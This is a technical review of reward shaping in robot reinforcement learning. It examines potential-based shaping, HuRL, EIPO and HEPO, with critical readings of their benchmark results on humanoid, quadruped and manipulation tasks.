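Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which nonzero potentials at final states reverse the best choice. A robot can step into either of two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a starting potential of 0, the robot gets $1000\gamma$ for choosing the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for choosing the second. It therefore chooses the first whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though the second has the higher original reward.

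Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step. That only moves the problem back by one step, because the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends fixes the problem. The robot still receives the shaping reward for its last step, and this reward cancels whatever potential the robot has built up.

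The rule applies to time limits too. If an attempt stops after 100 steps with the hand beside the handle, the engineer has to count the potential of that final state as zero, even though the same state has its usual potential mid-attempt. Otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot receives $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent, of the final state's potential as a reward for ending close to the handle.

### The sense in which the form is necessary

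Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if nothing is known about how the world behaves or what the task rewards, only potential-based rewards added to a robot's transitions are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The one exception is a simple rescaling of the task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that people often take this to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, when the actual claim is weaker.

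In the chain, for instance, a reward of 1 per forward step would be harmless if the robot could not step back, because going straight to the goal would then earn 2.8, more than anything else. But the engineer would have to rule out every loop, which is hard for a robot with dozens of joints. The potential-based form leaves the best policy unchanged even if there are loops.

### A head start for the critic

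The theorem is about which policies score best, so it says nothing about how fast a learner finds them. To see where any gain in speed comes from, consider PPO's simplest estimate of an action's advantage. With shaping, it is

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

where $v$ is the critic's prediction. At the beginning the critic predicts roughly zero everywhere, so actions that raise the potential look good even if no attempt has ever succeeded. As training proceeds, the critic learns the shaped values, which equal the ordinary values minus $\Phi$. The potentials in the formula then cancel, and the estimate is the same as it would have been without shaping. Shaping can therefore help only while the critic is still wrong.

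Shaping would not help if the learner waited for the complete return of each attempt, because all attempts from the same state would receive the same extra $-\Phi(s)$. Robotics implementations of PPO rely heavily on the critic and the next few rewards, as the settings of Bohlinger and Peters showed, so shaping may help them.

For Q-learning with a table of values, Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes exactly the same updates as one without them whose value estimates start at $\Phi$ instead of zero. Under most common rules for choosing actions, the two learners behave identically. The potential thus serves as a first guess at the values, and correcting a bad guess can take longer than learning without one.

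Even a sensible potential can give misleading rewards at first. If the cabinet's distance term is the potential and $\gamma = 0.99$, the potential is 0.64 at a distance of 0.5 from the handle. Moving the hand 0.005 closer in one step raises the potential to 0.645, but the shaping reward is $0.99 \times 0.645 - 0.64$, or about −0.001, because the discount subtracts more than the step adds.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective, because it changes these rewards without changing how the potential ranks states. It also finds limits to what a continuous potential can do. Subtracting 1 from the cabinet's potential makes the reward for the small step forward positive, but the hand then also receives about 0.004 per step for standing still at that distance. These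 errors all cancel over an attempt, but a learner with an untrained critic responds to them before then.

### The ideal potential

The best potential is the optimal value function $V^*$, the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from each state. In the chain, $V^*$ is 0.9 at the start and 1 in the middle. With these numbers as potentials, the total rewards are:

| Move | Task reward plus shaping |
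|---|---|
| Start to middle | $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$ |
| Middle to goal | $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ |
| Stay in the middle | $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 1 = -0.1$ |
| Middle back to start | $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 1 = -0.19$ |

Every correct move earns 0 and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward, so the robot can find the best policy by comparing single steps, without looking ahead. When chance affects the outcome of an action, the same holds for the expected rewards.

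An engineer who knew $V^*$ would not need to train the robot, so the method's practical value depends on whether a rough estimate of $V^*$ is easy to write. Klassen's slides show how Ng and colleagues wrote one for a grid in which the robot receives a reward of −1 per step and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. They divided the number of squares to the goal by 0.8 and negated the result. In a second grid, the robot had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended mostly on how many it had collected.

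For a robot arm, a good estimate is much harder to write. If the cabinet's drawer opens after $T$ more steps and stays open, the return is $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, so an accurate potential has to predict how long the best policy would still need. Distance to the handle is a poor predictor of this time. A gripper 10 centimetres away but facing the wrong way may have to back off and turn, and can need longer than one that is 30 centimetres away and correctly aligned. The time also depends on the speed of each joint, how close the joints are to their limits and whether the fingers have a firm grip.

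### Potentials learned from video

One alternative is to learn the potential from recordings. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to estimate from camera images how much of a manipulation task a robot has completed. They used about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulations and people. Annotators marked where each subtask ended, and every subtask counted for an equal share of the total progress, much as each flag did in the grid. The model needs one human demonstration of a new task. Its progress estimate then serves as the potential for a shaping reward, which is added to a reward for success.

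Tan and colleagues report that a real robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95 per cent in about 150 attempts, or an hour of practice. This is weak evidence for the potential-based form in particular, because the whole system produced the result, and a good progress estimate might have achieved much of it when used in another form of reward.

They also guarded against the model wrongly estimating high progress in unfamiliar scenes. The model makes one estimate by comparing the scene with the start of the task and another by comparing it with the goal. When the two disagree, the system mostly keeps its previous estimate. This precaution can help even though, by the theorem, no error in the potential can change the best policy. A policy with only 150 attempts to learn from may never get near the best one, and falsely high estimates can waste many of those attempts.

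A learned potential may also change while the robot trains. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation still works if each state keeps the potential it had when the robot visited it, so that the shaping reward is $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma warns that algorithms that store and reuse old experience lose the guarantee if they recompute the arrival state's potential with a newer version but keep the departure state's old one, because the terms no longer cancel.

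### Energy costs and other requirements

A potential-based term leaves the best policy unchanged, so it suits a reward that is only meant to help the robot learn. It cannot impose a requirement such as low energy use, because an energy penalty is meant to change which policy scores best.

Suppose an engineer still tries to express an energy penalty as a potential. The penalty depends on the motor commands, whereas a potential depends on the state, so the engineer adds an energy meter's reading to the state and sets the potential to $-c$ times that reading. The shaping reward then penalizes the robot for energy as it uses it. But the potential has to return to zero when the attempt ends, so the last step cancels all the earlier penalties. A robot that wasted energy throughout therefore has the same shaping total as one that used almost none.

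In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a more elaborate conversion, which turns any reward into a potential that depends on actions and changes over time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can alter the optimal policy, and suggested fading out the extra reward during training instead. Neither approach would help with an energy penalty that the engineer wants to keep.

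### A running humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a simulated MIT Humanoid with fixed arms and a policy controlling ten leg joints. They divided their reward terms largely in line with the theorem. The baseline reward contained velocity tracking and penalties for torque, jerky commands, joint limits and falls. The shaping terms rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 m, and straight, symmetrical legs.

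Jeon and colleagues trained three kinds of policy with PPO: one on the baseline reward only, one with the shaping terms added directly at every step, and one with the same terms used as potentials. They trained each kind ten times, with 1,000 updates and 4,096 simulated robots per run. To compare the policies fairly, they counted only the baseline reward.

Policies trained with potential-based shaping, direct terms, or no shaping reached similar scores. The potential-based policies scored slightly higher and learned slightly faster, while those trained with direct terms scored slightly lower than those trained without shaping. But without shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this.

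The final scores also varied less across the potential-based runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. With only ten runs of each kind, a twofold difference could easily be due to chance.

Jeon and colleagues found the clearest difference when they added one shaping term at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct shaping, large weights made the policy satisfy the shaping term at the expense of running. The reward for an upright torso did the most damage, because a running robot naturally leans and sways. The potential-based terms gave much more consistent results across the range. Even at the tuned weights, direct shaping pulled the body closer to its target height, with an average of 0.596 m compared with 0.639 m for potential-based shaping.

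There is a complication. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the discount in the shaping reward, so they used $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, while PPO still discounted future rewards with $\gamma = 0.99$. They acknowledge that this gives up strict invariance. The size of the departure follows from rewriting the term:

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

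The part in brackets is true potential-based shaping, and the rest is a direct reward with 1 per cent of the weight. Every potential had a tuned weight of 1, so each one influenced the ranking of policies like a direct reward with a weight of 0.01. The actual direct terms had weights of 5, 2 and 1. At ten times the tuned value, the potentials were equivalent to direct weights of 0.1, which is no more than the lowest weight in any direct term's range.

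The potentials were therefore bound to look less sensitive to their weights. The benefit is real, since the method is meant to remove most of the influence on the final policy. But the experiment did not include direct terms with very small weights, so it doesn't show how much better potentials are than those. Potentials are still useful to an engineer, because a weight that is ten times too large does little harm.

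### Shortening the horizon and restoring it

If the potential were exactly $V^*$, a robot could learn from single steps. But a standard algorithm with $\gamma = 0.99$ still tries to estimate the effects of each action over roughly the next 100 steps, with all the noise in those steps. Jeon and colleagues mention work by Westenbroek and colleagues that used a discount factor of zero to learn on real hardware. Westenbroek's group had to raise the discount factor when the value estimate was too inaccurate.

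Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned this trade-off into a general method, HuRL. The engineer supplies an estimate $\Phi$ of the optimal value function, and a mixing coefficient $\mu$ between 0 and 1 determines how much the learner relies on it:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\mu)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \mu\gamma$$

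Here $s'$ is the next state. At $\mu = 0$ the learner looks only one step ahead and uses the estimate for everything after that. At $\mu = 1$ the estimate drops out, leaving the original task. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mu = 0.95$, the discount factor is 0.94 and the learner looks about 17 steps ahead instead of 100. HuRL starts with a lower $\mu$ and raises it during training. The robot's attempts keep their usual length, and only the rewards and discount used in the updates change.

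Cheng and colleagues show that HuRL amounts to potential-based shaping with $\Phi$ plus a lower discount factor, written so that values keep their original scale. Because the discount factor is lower, policy invariance is not guaranteed until $\mu$ reaches 1.

The chain shows what can go wrong in the meantime. Suppose the estimate for the middle position is 1.5 instead of the correct value of 1. At $\mu = 0$, a robot in the middle gets 1 for stepping to the goal and $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$ for staying, so it stays. In general, staying forever is worth

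$$\frac{1.35\,(1-\mu)}{1 - 0.9\mu}$$

This drops below 1 once $\mu$ exceeds about 0.78, and from then on the robot finishes the task. Under potential-based shaping with the same mistaken estimate, finishing would be the best choice from the beginning.

Cheng and colleagues divide the final policy's shortfall into two parts. One comes from imperfect learning on the modified task, and a shorter horizon makes it easier to reduce. The other, the bias, comes from solving the modified task instead of the real one. The bias is zero if the estimate is exactly $V^*$. If the estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, ignoring any constant offset, the bias is at most

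$$\left(\frac{1-\mu\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 \varepsilon$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 35 times $\varepsilon$ at $\mu = 0.95$ and 10,000 times $\varepsilon$ at $\mu = 0$. These are worst cases, but they show how accurate the estimate must be when the horizon is very short.

The bias is much smaller when the estimates are cautious, meaning that the estimate for each state is no higher than the most the robot can get by adding an action's reward to the discounted estimate for the next state. The 1.5 in the chain fails this test, because the best available action gives only 1.35. In HuRL, an estimate that is too high can attract the robot to a place where it should not stay. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues instead requires estimates that are not too low, because a low estimate can rule out a good route.

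Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated control tasks, with 30 final runs for each method and soft actor-critic (SAC) as the learning algorithm. In one task, an arm had to reach a point and received a reward of -1 at every step until it got there. With an estimate based mainly on the distance to the target, HuRL learned quickly, while plain SAC and SAC with potential-based shaping both did poorly. In the other four tasks, the estimate came from a network trained on attempts by earlier policies. HuRL generally learned faster in these tasks too, but the gain was small for a running cheetah, and it may have settled on a worse solution for a swimmer.

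Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping in these tests. Cheng and colleagues explain that shaping changes the scale of the rewards and values, to which SAC is very sensitive. Their tuning also favoured the alternatives. They tuned the learning rate for plain SAC and kept it when they added shaping, and for HuRL they tuned two further settings on every task. The result shows that a badly scaled potential can hurt learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged, but shaping might have done better if they had retuned the learning rate for it.

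HuRL's guarantee depends on eventually restoring the full horizon, but the best results on the hopping robot came from hardly restoring it at all. The best schedule kept $\mu$ at nearly 0.95 throughout training, and constant values above 0.98 made performance worse. HuRL's performance therefore depends heavily on the quality of the value estimate, which is hard to judge in advance for a complicated robot. Lee and colleagues later tested both HuRL and potential-based shaping on their 29 robot tasks, using heuristics that engineers had written as rewards rather than as estimates of value.

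## Requiring the policy to beat the one trained on heuristics

On those 29 tasks, neither HuRL nor potential-based shaping did as well as training on the heuristic reward. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers have been seeking the wrong guarantee. In their view, a heuristic may change which policy is best, provided that the trained policy does at least as well at the task as the heuristic policy $\pi_H$. A requirement that a policy score at least as high on $J$ as some reference policy is called a policy improvement constraint.

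### An earlier constraint, for exploration bonuses

Hong and Agrawal, two of the three researchers, had already worked on such a constraint with a different reference policy. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, wanted to make exploration bonuses more dependable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are scarce, a learner trained on the score plus such a bonus does far better than one trained on the score alone. In James Bond it does far worse, possibly because it keeps exploring when it could be scoring. Across 61 games, runs with a standard bonus beat runs without one in 49 per cent of comparisons.

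An exploration bonus can count as a heuristic reward, so let $H$ stand for its expected discounted total. Chen and colleagues set the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi')$$

The bonus $h$ may influence how the policy learns, but the final policy must do as well on the task as any policy can. Since the best possible task score is unknown, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) trains a second policy, $\pi_J$, on the task reward $r$ alone and uses its current score as the reference. The main policy learns from the reward $(1+\alpha)r + h$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\alpha$ rises while the main policy scores below $\pi_J$ and falls while it scores above.

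On a small test map, a goal at the top gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there, while dots keep appearing in new places along a corridor at the bottom, which keeps triggering the novelty bonus. The dots distracted an agent trained on the sum of the two rewards, and it did worse than one trained on the goal reward alone. EIPO did best. Its weight $\alpha$ fell for roughly the first half-million steps, which gave the bonus more influence, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

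On the Atari games, EIPO beat training on the score alone in 65 per cent of comparisons, and beat a fixed schedule that gradually faded out the bonus in 59 per cent. In most games $\alpha$ rose during training, as such a schedule assumes, but in some it fell, apparently because those learners needed more exploration late in training. The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues changed the bonus but kept the same settings for $\alpha$. They suggested that the method might also balance other auxiliary rewards.

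### Saving energy without giving up speed

In 2024, an overlapping team, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, tried this on a four-legged robot in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*. They made energy use the secondary objective. The robot should learn the policy that uses the least energy among those that do the task as well as possible. They compared EIPO with PPO trained on the task reward minus a weighted energy penalty, and tried nine weights, including zero.

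In simulation on flat ground, EIPO earned more task reward than PPO did with any of the nine weights, at every commanded speed up to 1 m/s. It used slightly more energy than PPO with the tuned weight. On rough ground, it matched PPO at low speeds and did better from 0.4 m/s upwards, while using less energy than PPO with the tuned weight. PPO without any energy penalty did badly on rough ground, so the penalty helped the robot learn the task as well as saving power. Mahankali and colleagues report that EIPO also performed the task better than PPO on the real robot.

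The simulated results come from only three training runs per setting. The method may also still need some tuning, because the starting weight on energy was 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 on rough ground. The strict priority on task performance won't suit an owner who would accept a slightly slower robot that runs twice as long on a battery, because the constraint rules out any energy saving that reduces task performance.

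### The argument for improvement

Lee and colleagues kept the machinery of EIPO and changed the reference policy. Their argument has five steps:

1. Engineers add a heuristic because they want a policy that does better at the task than training on $r$ alone would give them.
2. Policy invariance is a statement about the best possible policy, and a training run with limited data usually stops short of that policy.
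3. When the task reward is sparse or hard to optimise, the heuristic policy usually does better at the task than the task-only policy, so $J(\pi_H) > J(\pi_J)$.
4. The heuristic also distorts the task, so $\pi_H$ may fall well short of what the robot could do.
5. The useful guarantee is therefore that the new policy does at least as well as $\pi_H$, and training should use $r$ to get beyond it.

The second step matters most, and Lee and colleagues use it to summarise their argument in the abstract of the 2024 conference version. They say that invariance ensures convergence to the best policy but doesn't guarantee how a policy trained on finite data will compare with one trained on a biased heuristic. This is correct. In the HuRL experiments of Cheng and colleagues, for example, shaping made learning worse. The third step is an empirical claim, and the benchmark results support it for rewards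 that experts have tuned. The first step fits terms meant to aid learning better than terms that express requirements, such as a torque penalty that an engineer adds to protect the gears rather than to raise $J$.

The two guarantees are less opposed than the conclusion suggests. A policy that met EIPO's constraint exactly would be optimal for the task, and so would do at least as well as $\pi_H$. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies however badly a training run goes, whereas a guarantee about the trained policy holds only if training produces a policy that satisfies it.

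### From the constraint to a reward

The method of Lee and colleagues is called Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization, or HEPO. It sets the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$$

A policy-gradient algorithm can't handle a constraint like this directly, so HEPO moves it into the objective with a multiplier:

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) + \alpha\big(J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)\big)$$

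If $\pi$ does worse at the task than $\pi_H$, the bracket is negative, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the total lower. The minimisation over $\alpha$ can then push the total down without limit, so a policy that violates the constraint cannot be the solution. If $\pi$ does better than $\pi_H$, the bracket is positive and the lowest total comes from $\alpha = 0$. (One line in the paper's appendix prints the $\alpha$ term with a minus sign, but the next line follows only if the sign is a plus.)

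For a fixed $\alpha$, the score of $\pi_H$ is just a number that $\pi$ can't affect. What remains for $\pi$ to maximise is $(1+\alpha)J(\pi) + H(\pi)$, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward

$$(1+\alpha)\,r(s_t,a_t) + h(s_t,a_t)$$

at each step. An engineer who mixes $r$ and $h$ by hand has to guess a fixed weight before training. HEPO adjusts the weight as it goes, according to which of the two policies is currently better at the task.

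### Two policies that share their attempts

HEPO needs a heuristic policy for the comparison. Training one beforehand would double the data required, so HEPO trains $\pi$ and $\pi_H$ side by side. In each round, each policy makes half of the attempts and both learn from all of them, $\pi$ from the combined reward and $\pi_H$ from $h$ alone. The total number of attempts is the same as for ordinary PPO.

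Learning from another policy's attempts requires a correction, because $\pi$ might seldom do what $\pi_H$ did. PPO's probability ratio makes this correction. When $\pi$ learns from an attempt by $\pi_H$, the ratio's denominator is the probability that $\pi_H$ gave to the action. The usual clipping still applies, so the two policies can learn less from each other the more they differ.

Sharing attempts could help considerably when the task reward is sparse. Suppose the heuristic leads $\pi_H$ to the drawer handle, and in one attempt the drawer happens to open. The simulator records both $r$ and $h$ for that attempt, so $\pi$ can learn from a success it did not produce.

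The attempts also show which policy is ahead. HEPO estimates the gap from advantages, using the identity

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_H) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_r^{\pi_H}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $A_r^{\pi_H}$ is an action's advantage under $\pi_H$, measured with the task reward. It is the average of $r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$ over possible next states, where $v$ is the task return that $\pi_H$ would collect on average from a state. In the discounted sum over an attempt by $\pi$, all the $v$ terms except the first cancel, as potentials do in shaping. This leaves the task return of $\pi$ minus $v(s_0)$, and the average of $v(s_0)$ is $J(\pi_H)$.

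The same identity works in reverse, with attempts by $\pi_H$ and advantages by the standards of $\pi$. HEPO averages the two estimates so that it can use the whole batch. Let $\hat A_{\pi}$ be the estimate from the attempts of $\pi$, and $\hat A_{\pi_H}$ the estimate from those of $\pi_H$. The update with step size $\eta$ is

$$\alpha \;\leftarrow\; \alpha - \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\hat A_{\pi} - \hat A_{\pi_H}\right)$$

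Suppose $\alpha$ is 0, the step size is 0.01, and the estimates are $-2$ and $+2$. Both estimates indicate that $\pi$ is doing worse at the task than $\pi_H$. The new value of $\alpha$ is $0 - 0.005 \times (-2 - 2) = 0.02$, so the weight on the task reward rises from 1 to 1.02. If the signs were reversed, the formula would give $-0.02$, and HEPO would leave $\alpha$ at 0.

In practice the estimates fluctuate a lot, so Lee and colleagues take the median of the last eight and pass it to Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales its steps. With Adam, a persistent gap moves $\alpha$ by about the step size in each round, regardless of the gap's size.

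### What the constraint would add with perfect training

The constraint turns out to be redundant for a learner that always finds the best policy. Suppose $\pi_H$ really does maximise $H$, and call the policy that maximises $J + H$ without any constraint $\pi^*$. Then $\pi^*$ has at least as high a value of $J + H$ as $\pi_H$ has, and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_H) \;\ge\; H(\pi_H) - H(\pi^*) \;\ge\; 0$$

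The last step holds because no policy has a higher $H$ than $\pi_H$. So $\pi^*$ meets the constraint even without $\alpha$, as does a policy that maximises $J + \lambda H$ for any positive weight $\lambda$. EIPO's constraint instead requires the highest possible $J$, which the policy that maximises $J + H$ often won't reach.

In the fast-walking humanoid example, the human-like gait made progress of 1.0 per step and received 1 for style, while the stranger gait made progress of 1.5 and received nothing for style. If $h$ is the style term, $\pi_H$ walks like a human and sets a floor of 1.0. The human-like gait also has the higher $J + H$, at 2.0 against 1.5. A policy that walks like a human therefore satisfies the constraint, $\alpha$ stays at 0, and HEPO does not push the policy toward the faster gait. EIPO's ideal floor of 1.5 would rule out the human-like gait.

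HEPO can still beat $\pi_H$, because $J$ also appears in the objective. If the style term were worth only 0.4, the faster gait would have the higher $J + H$ (1.5 against 1.4), even though $H$ alone would still be higher for the human-like one. But training on $J + H$ with no constraint would also lead to the faster gait. The constraint can make a difference only because real training is imperfect, for instance when $\pi$ gets stuck while $\pi_H$ goes on improving. This fits Lee and colleagues' emphasis on finite data, and it means HEPO has to be justified by experiments.

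### Results on 29 robot tasks

Lee and colleagues compared seven training methods, with five runs of each per task. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is the task return of a random policy and 1 is that of the policy trained with PPO on the heuristic alone. They dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the runs to limit the influence of extreme results, then averaged the rest.

| Training method | What the policy maximises | Performance on $J$ over the 29 tasks |
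|---|---|---|
| Task-only | $J$ | Generally worse than training with heuristics |
| Heuristic-only | $H$ | The standard of comparison |
| Mixed | $J + H$ | Slightly worse than heuristic-only |
| Potential-based shaping | $J$, with $h$ as the potential | No better than task-only |
| HuRL | $J$, with $h$ as the estimate of future value | Better than task-only but not heuristic-only |
| EIPO | $J + H$, with $\pi_J$ as the reference | Better than task-only but not heuristic-only |
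| HEPO | $J + H$, with $\pi_H$ as the reference | Better than heuristic-only |

HEPO had a 62 per cent probability of improvement over heuristic-only training. This is roughly the chance that a random HEPO run beats a random heuristic-only run on the same task. The confidence interval was entirely above 50 per cent. The advantage is moderate, since heuristic-only training would still do better more than a third of the time, and the probability does not measure the size of the gains. But the heuristic-only runs were a demanding comparison because they used the benchmark's own PPO settings and the rewards its designers had engineered. HEPO used the same PPO settings for each of its two policies.

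The mixed method's result is odd because, by the inequality above, a perfect learner trained on $J + H$ would do at least as well at the task as one trained on $H$. Lee and colleagues suggest that the right weight between the two rewards differs too much between tasks for one weight to suit them all. They chose a weight of 1 after trying several on three tasks, then used it on every task. But a poor weight cannot make the best policy for the mixed reward do worse at the task than $\pi_H$, so the shortfall must have come from training. For example, a sparse task reward adds noise to each update, and its scale may not suit PPO's settings.

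The heuristic reward $h$ and the task reward $r$ also overlap. In the Ant code, $h$ already contains the progress reward $r$, so adding $r$ to $h$ doubles the weight on progress. The cabinet's $h$ includes a bonus for opening the drawer past the success threshold. Training on $h$ alone therefore still rewards the task itself, and its good results don't show that learning aids alone would be enough.

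### Whether the comparison was fair to shaping

Lee and colleagues read the poor result for potential-based shaping as evidence that the invariance guarantee "rarely holds in practice". The result shows that the guarantee was of little use in these runs, but not that it failed to hold. The guarantee is a theorem about the ranking of policies, and training may not have reached the best policy in any of the runs.

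Shaping was of little use partly because Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, which gave a shaping reward of $\gamma h_{t+1} - h_t$. A good potential estimates the total reward still to come, whereas $h$ scores a single step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that earns $h = 2$ at every step has a heuristic return of 200, but the shaping reward uses a potential of only 2.

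Using $h$ as a potential is especially awkward for Ant because much of its $h$ is progress during the last step, which measures speed. The robot is therefore rewarded for speeding up, and once it runs at a steady pace, it receives $0.99h - h$, a small penalty on every step. An engineer who wanted a potential for Ant would more naturally use closeness to the target. The existing task reward already does that, since the code computes progress as the difference between successive values of a variable called "potentials". The theorem also requires the potential to be a function of the state alone, but in the cabinet task $h$ includes a penalty on motor commands.

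The same objection applies to HuRL, which Cheng and colleagues designed around an estimate of the optimal value function. When Jeon and colleagues chose potentials specifically for shaping, shaping did not worsen a humanoid's running and may have helped slightly. The results on the 29 tasks are therefore a reason not to use an existing heuristic reward unchanged as a potential, but they provide little evidence about potentials that engineers design for shaping.

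A second comparison was more favorable to HuRL. Lee and colleagues built HEPO into HuRL's own soft actor-critic code and tested it on the reaching task from the HuRL experiments. HEPO matched HuRL and beat plain soft actor-critic, even though HuRL's settings were tuned for this task and HEPO's were not. The result is encouraging, but it is only a tie with HuRL on one task.

### Rewards written by students

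If HEPO makes good use of expert heuristics, it might also work well with poor ones. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience of machine learning and robotics, to write heuristic rewards for the cabinet task in a short time. The students could train a policy, look at videos and learning curves, and revise. One group used HEPO and the other used PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit the same algorithm, the problem Booth and colleagues had identified. Lee and colleagues then trained policies with both algorithms on all twelve final rewards.

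In the results, 1 is the score of PPO with the benchmark's expert reward:

| Method | Average score without the extreme quarters (95% interval) | Probability of beating heuristic-only |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic-only PPO | 0.44 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.50 |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| HEPO | 0.94 (0.85 to 1.03) | 0.73 |

With hastily written rewards, HEPO performed almost as well as PPO does with an expert-written reward. It significantly outperformed heuristic-only PPO on nine of the twelve rewards.

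Some of the rewards had the same terms as the original but different weights. One student gave the action penalty a weight of 1 instead of the experts' 7.5. With that reward, PPO's performance dropped below the expert level, but HEPO's did not. This suggests that HEPO tolerates badly scaled terms better than PPO does. Two other students got the sign of the distance term wrong, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. That mistake is worse than a bad weight because it steers exploration in the wrong direction.

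This is the paper's most impressive result, but all twelve rewards are for a single task, in which the task reward is a clean record of success. The interval for the probability of beating heuristic-only training runs from 0.73 to 0.74, which is far too narrow to account for which students were chosen. If HEPO had always lost on just one reward where it had always won, the average would have fallen by about 8 percentage points.

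The 2024 abstract went further and claimed that the method beats the heuristic policy "regardless of the heuristic rewards' quality". By the paper's own significance test, three of the twelve rewards are exceptions. HEPO's performance also depended heavily on the heuristic. Across the twelve rewards, its average score had a correlation of 0.9 with that of heuristic-only PPO, so students whose rewards worked badly with PPO tended to get weaker HEPO policies too. HEPO can improve the results of both good and bad rewards while leaving their ranking nearly unchanged. The 2025 abstract drops the quoted phrase and claims good performance even with heuristics from non-experts.

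### Which part of the method helps

Lee and colleagues varied the parts of HEPO on Ant, the cabinet task, and a robotic hand called Allegro. Replacing $\pi_H$ with the task-only policy as the reference made performance notably worse, in some cases worse than heuristic-only training. This is consistent with their argument, since a weak reference is easy to beat. But the replacement also changes the data, because half of the attempts then come from a policy that has never received a heuristic reward and may hardly ever touch the drawer.

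In another variation, the two policies took turns collecting whole batches, as they do in EIPO. Performance dipped midway through training and never caught up with that of the version in which both policies collect data in every round. Lee and colleagues suspect that a batch from one policy contains too little of what the other would do. Changing the weight on the heuristic had little effect on HEPO but a large effect on the mixed method. Changing the initial value of $\alpha$ also had little effect on HEPO.

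None of these tests keeps both policies and their shared attempts while holding $\alpha$ at 0. Such a test would show how much of the gain comes from the constraint and how much from letting a policy trained on $J + H$ learn from the attempts of $\pi_H$. The question is open because a perfect learner would not need the constraint, and because the published settings leave its strength unclear. The paper gives a step size of 0.01 for $\alpha$, but the example command in the released code, Improbable AI's *Improbable-AI/hepo*, uses 0.0001. The code's instructions suggest 1,500 rounds of training for the cabinet. With one Adam update per round, $\alpha$ could climb to about 15 at the paper's step size but only to about 0.15 at the code's. At the smaller step size, the weight on the task reward would stay close to 1, and HEPO would be close to the mixed method with shared data.

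Anyone who wants to reproduce the results would have to settle this first. The code makes that practical because it includes commands for the task-only, heuristic-only and HEPO runs and suggests a training length for each task. No independent group appears to have published a replication. The evidence for both EIPO and HEPO on robots comes from overlapping teams associated with the same MIT laboratory.

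Lee and colleagues also report some evidence from outside robotics. On Montezuma's Revenge, with an exploration bonus as the heuristic, HEPO did better than EIPO. It matched the final score of PPO with the same bonus in a fifth of the 2 billion frames PPO needed.

### When the floor is too low

Requiring a policy to score at least $J(\pi_H)$ protects the task only as well as $\pi_H$ performs it. If the heuristic policy hovers at the handle and never opens the drawer, $J(\pi_H)$ is 0, and every policy meets the requirement, including another that only hovers. The estimated gap between two such policies is 0 apart from noise, so $\alpha$ does not systematically increase, and HEPO trains on $r + h$ with nothing to stop $h$ from dominating. A lucky success would still earn some task reward, and sharing attempts might let both policies learn from it, but neither effect depends on the constraint.

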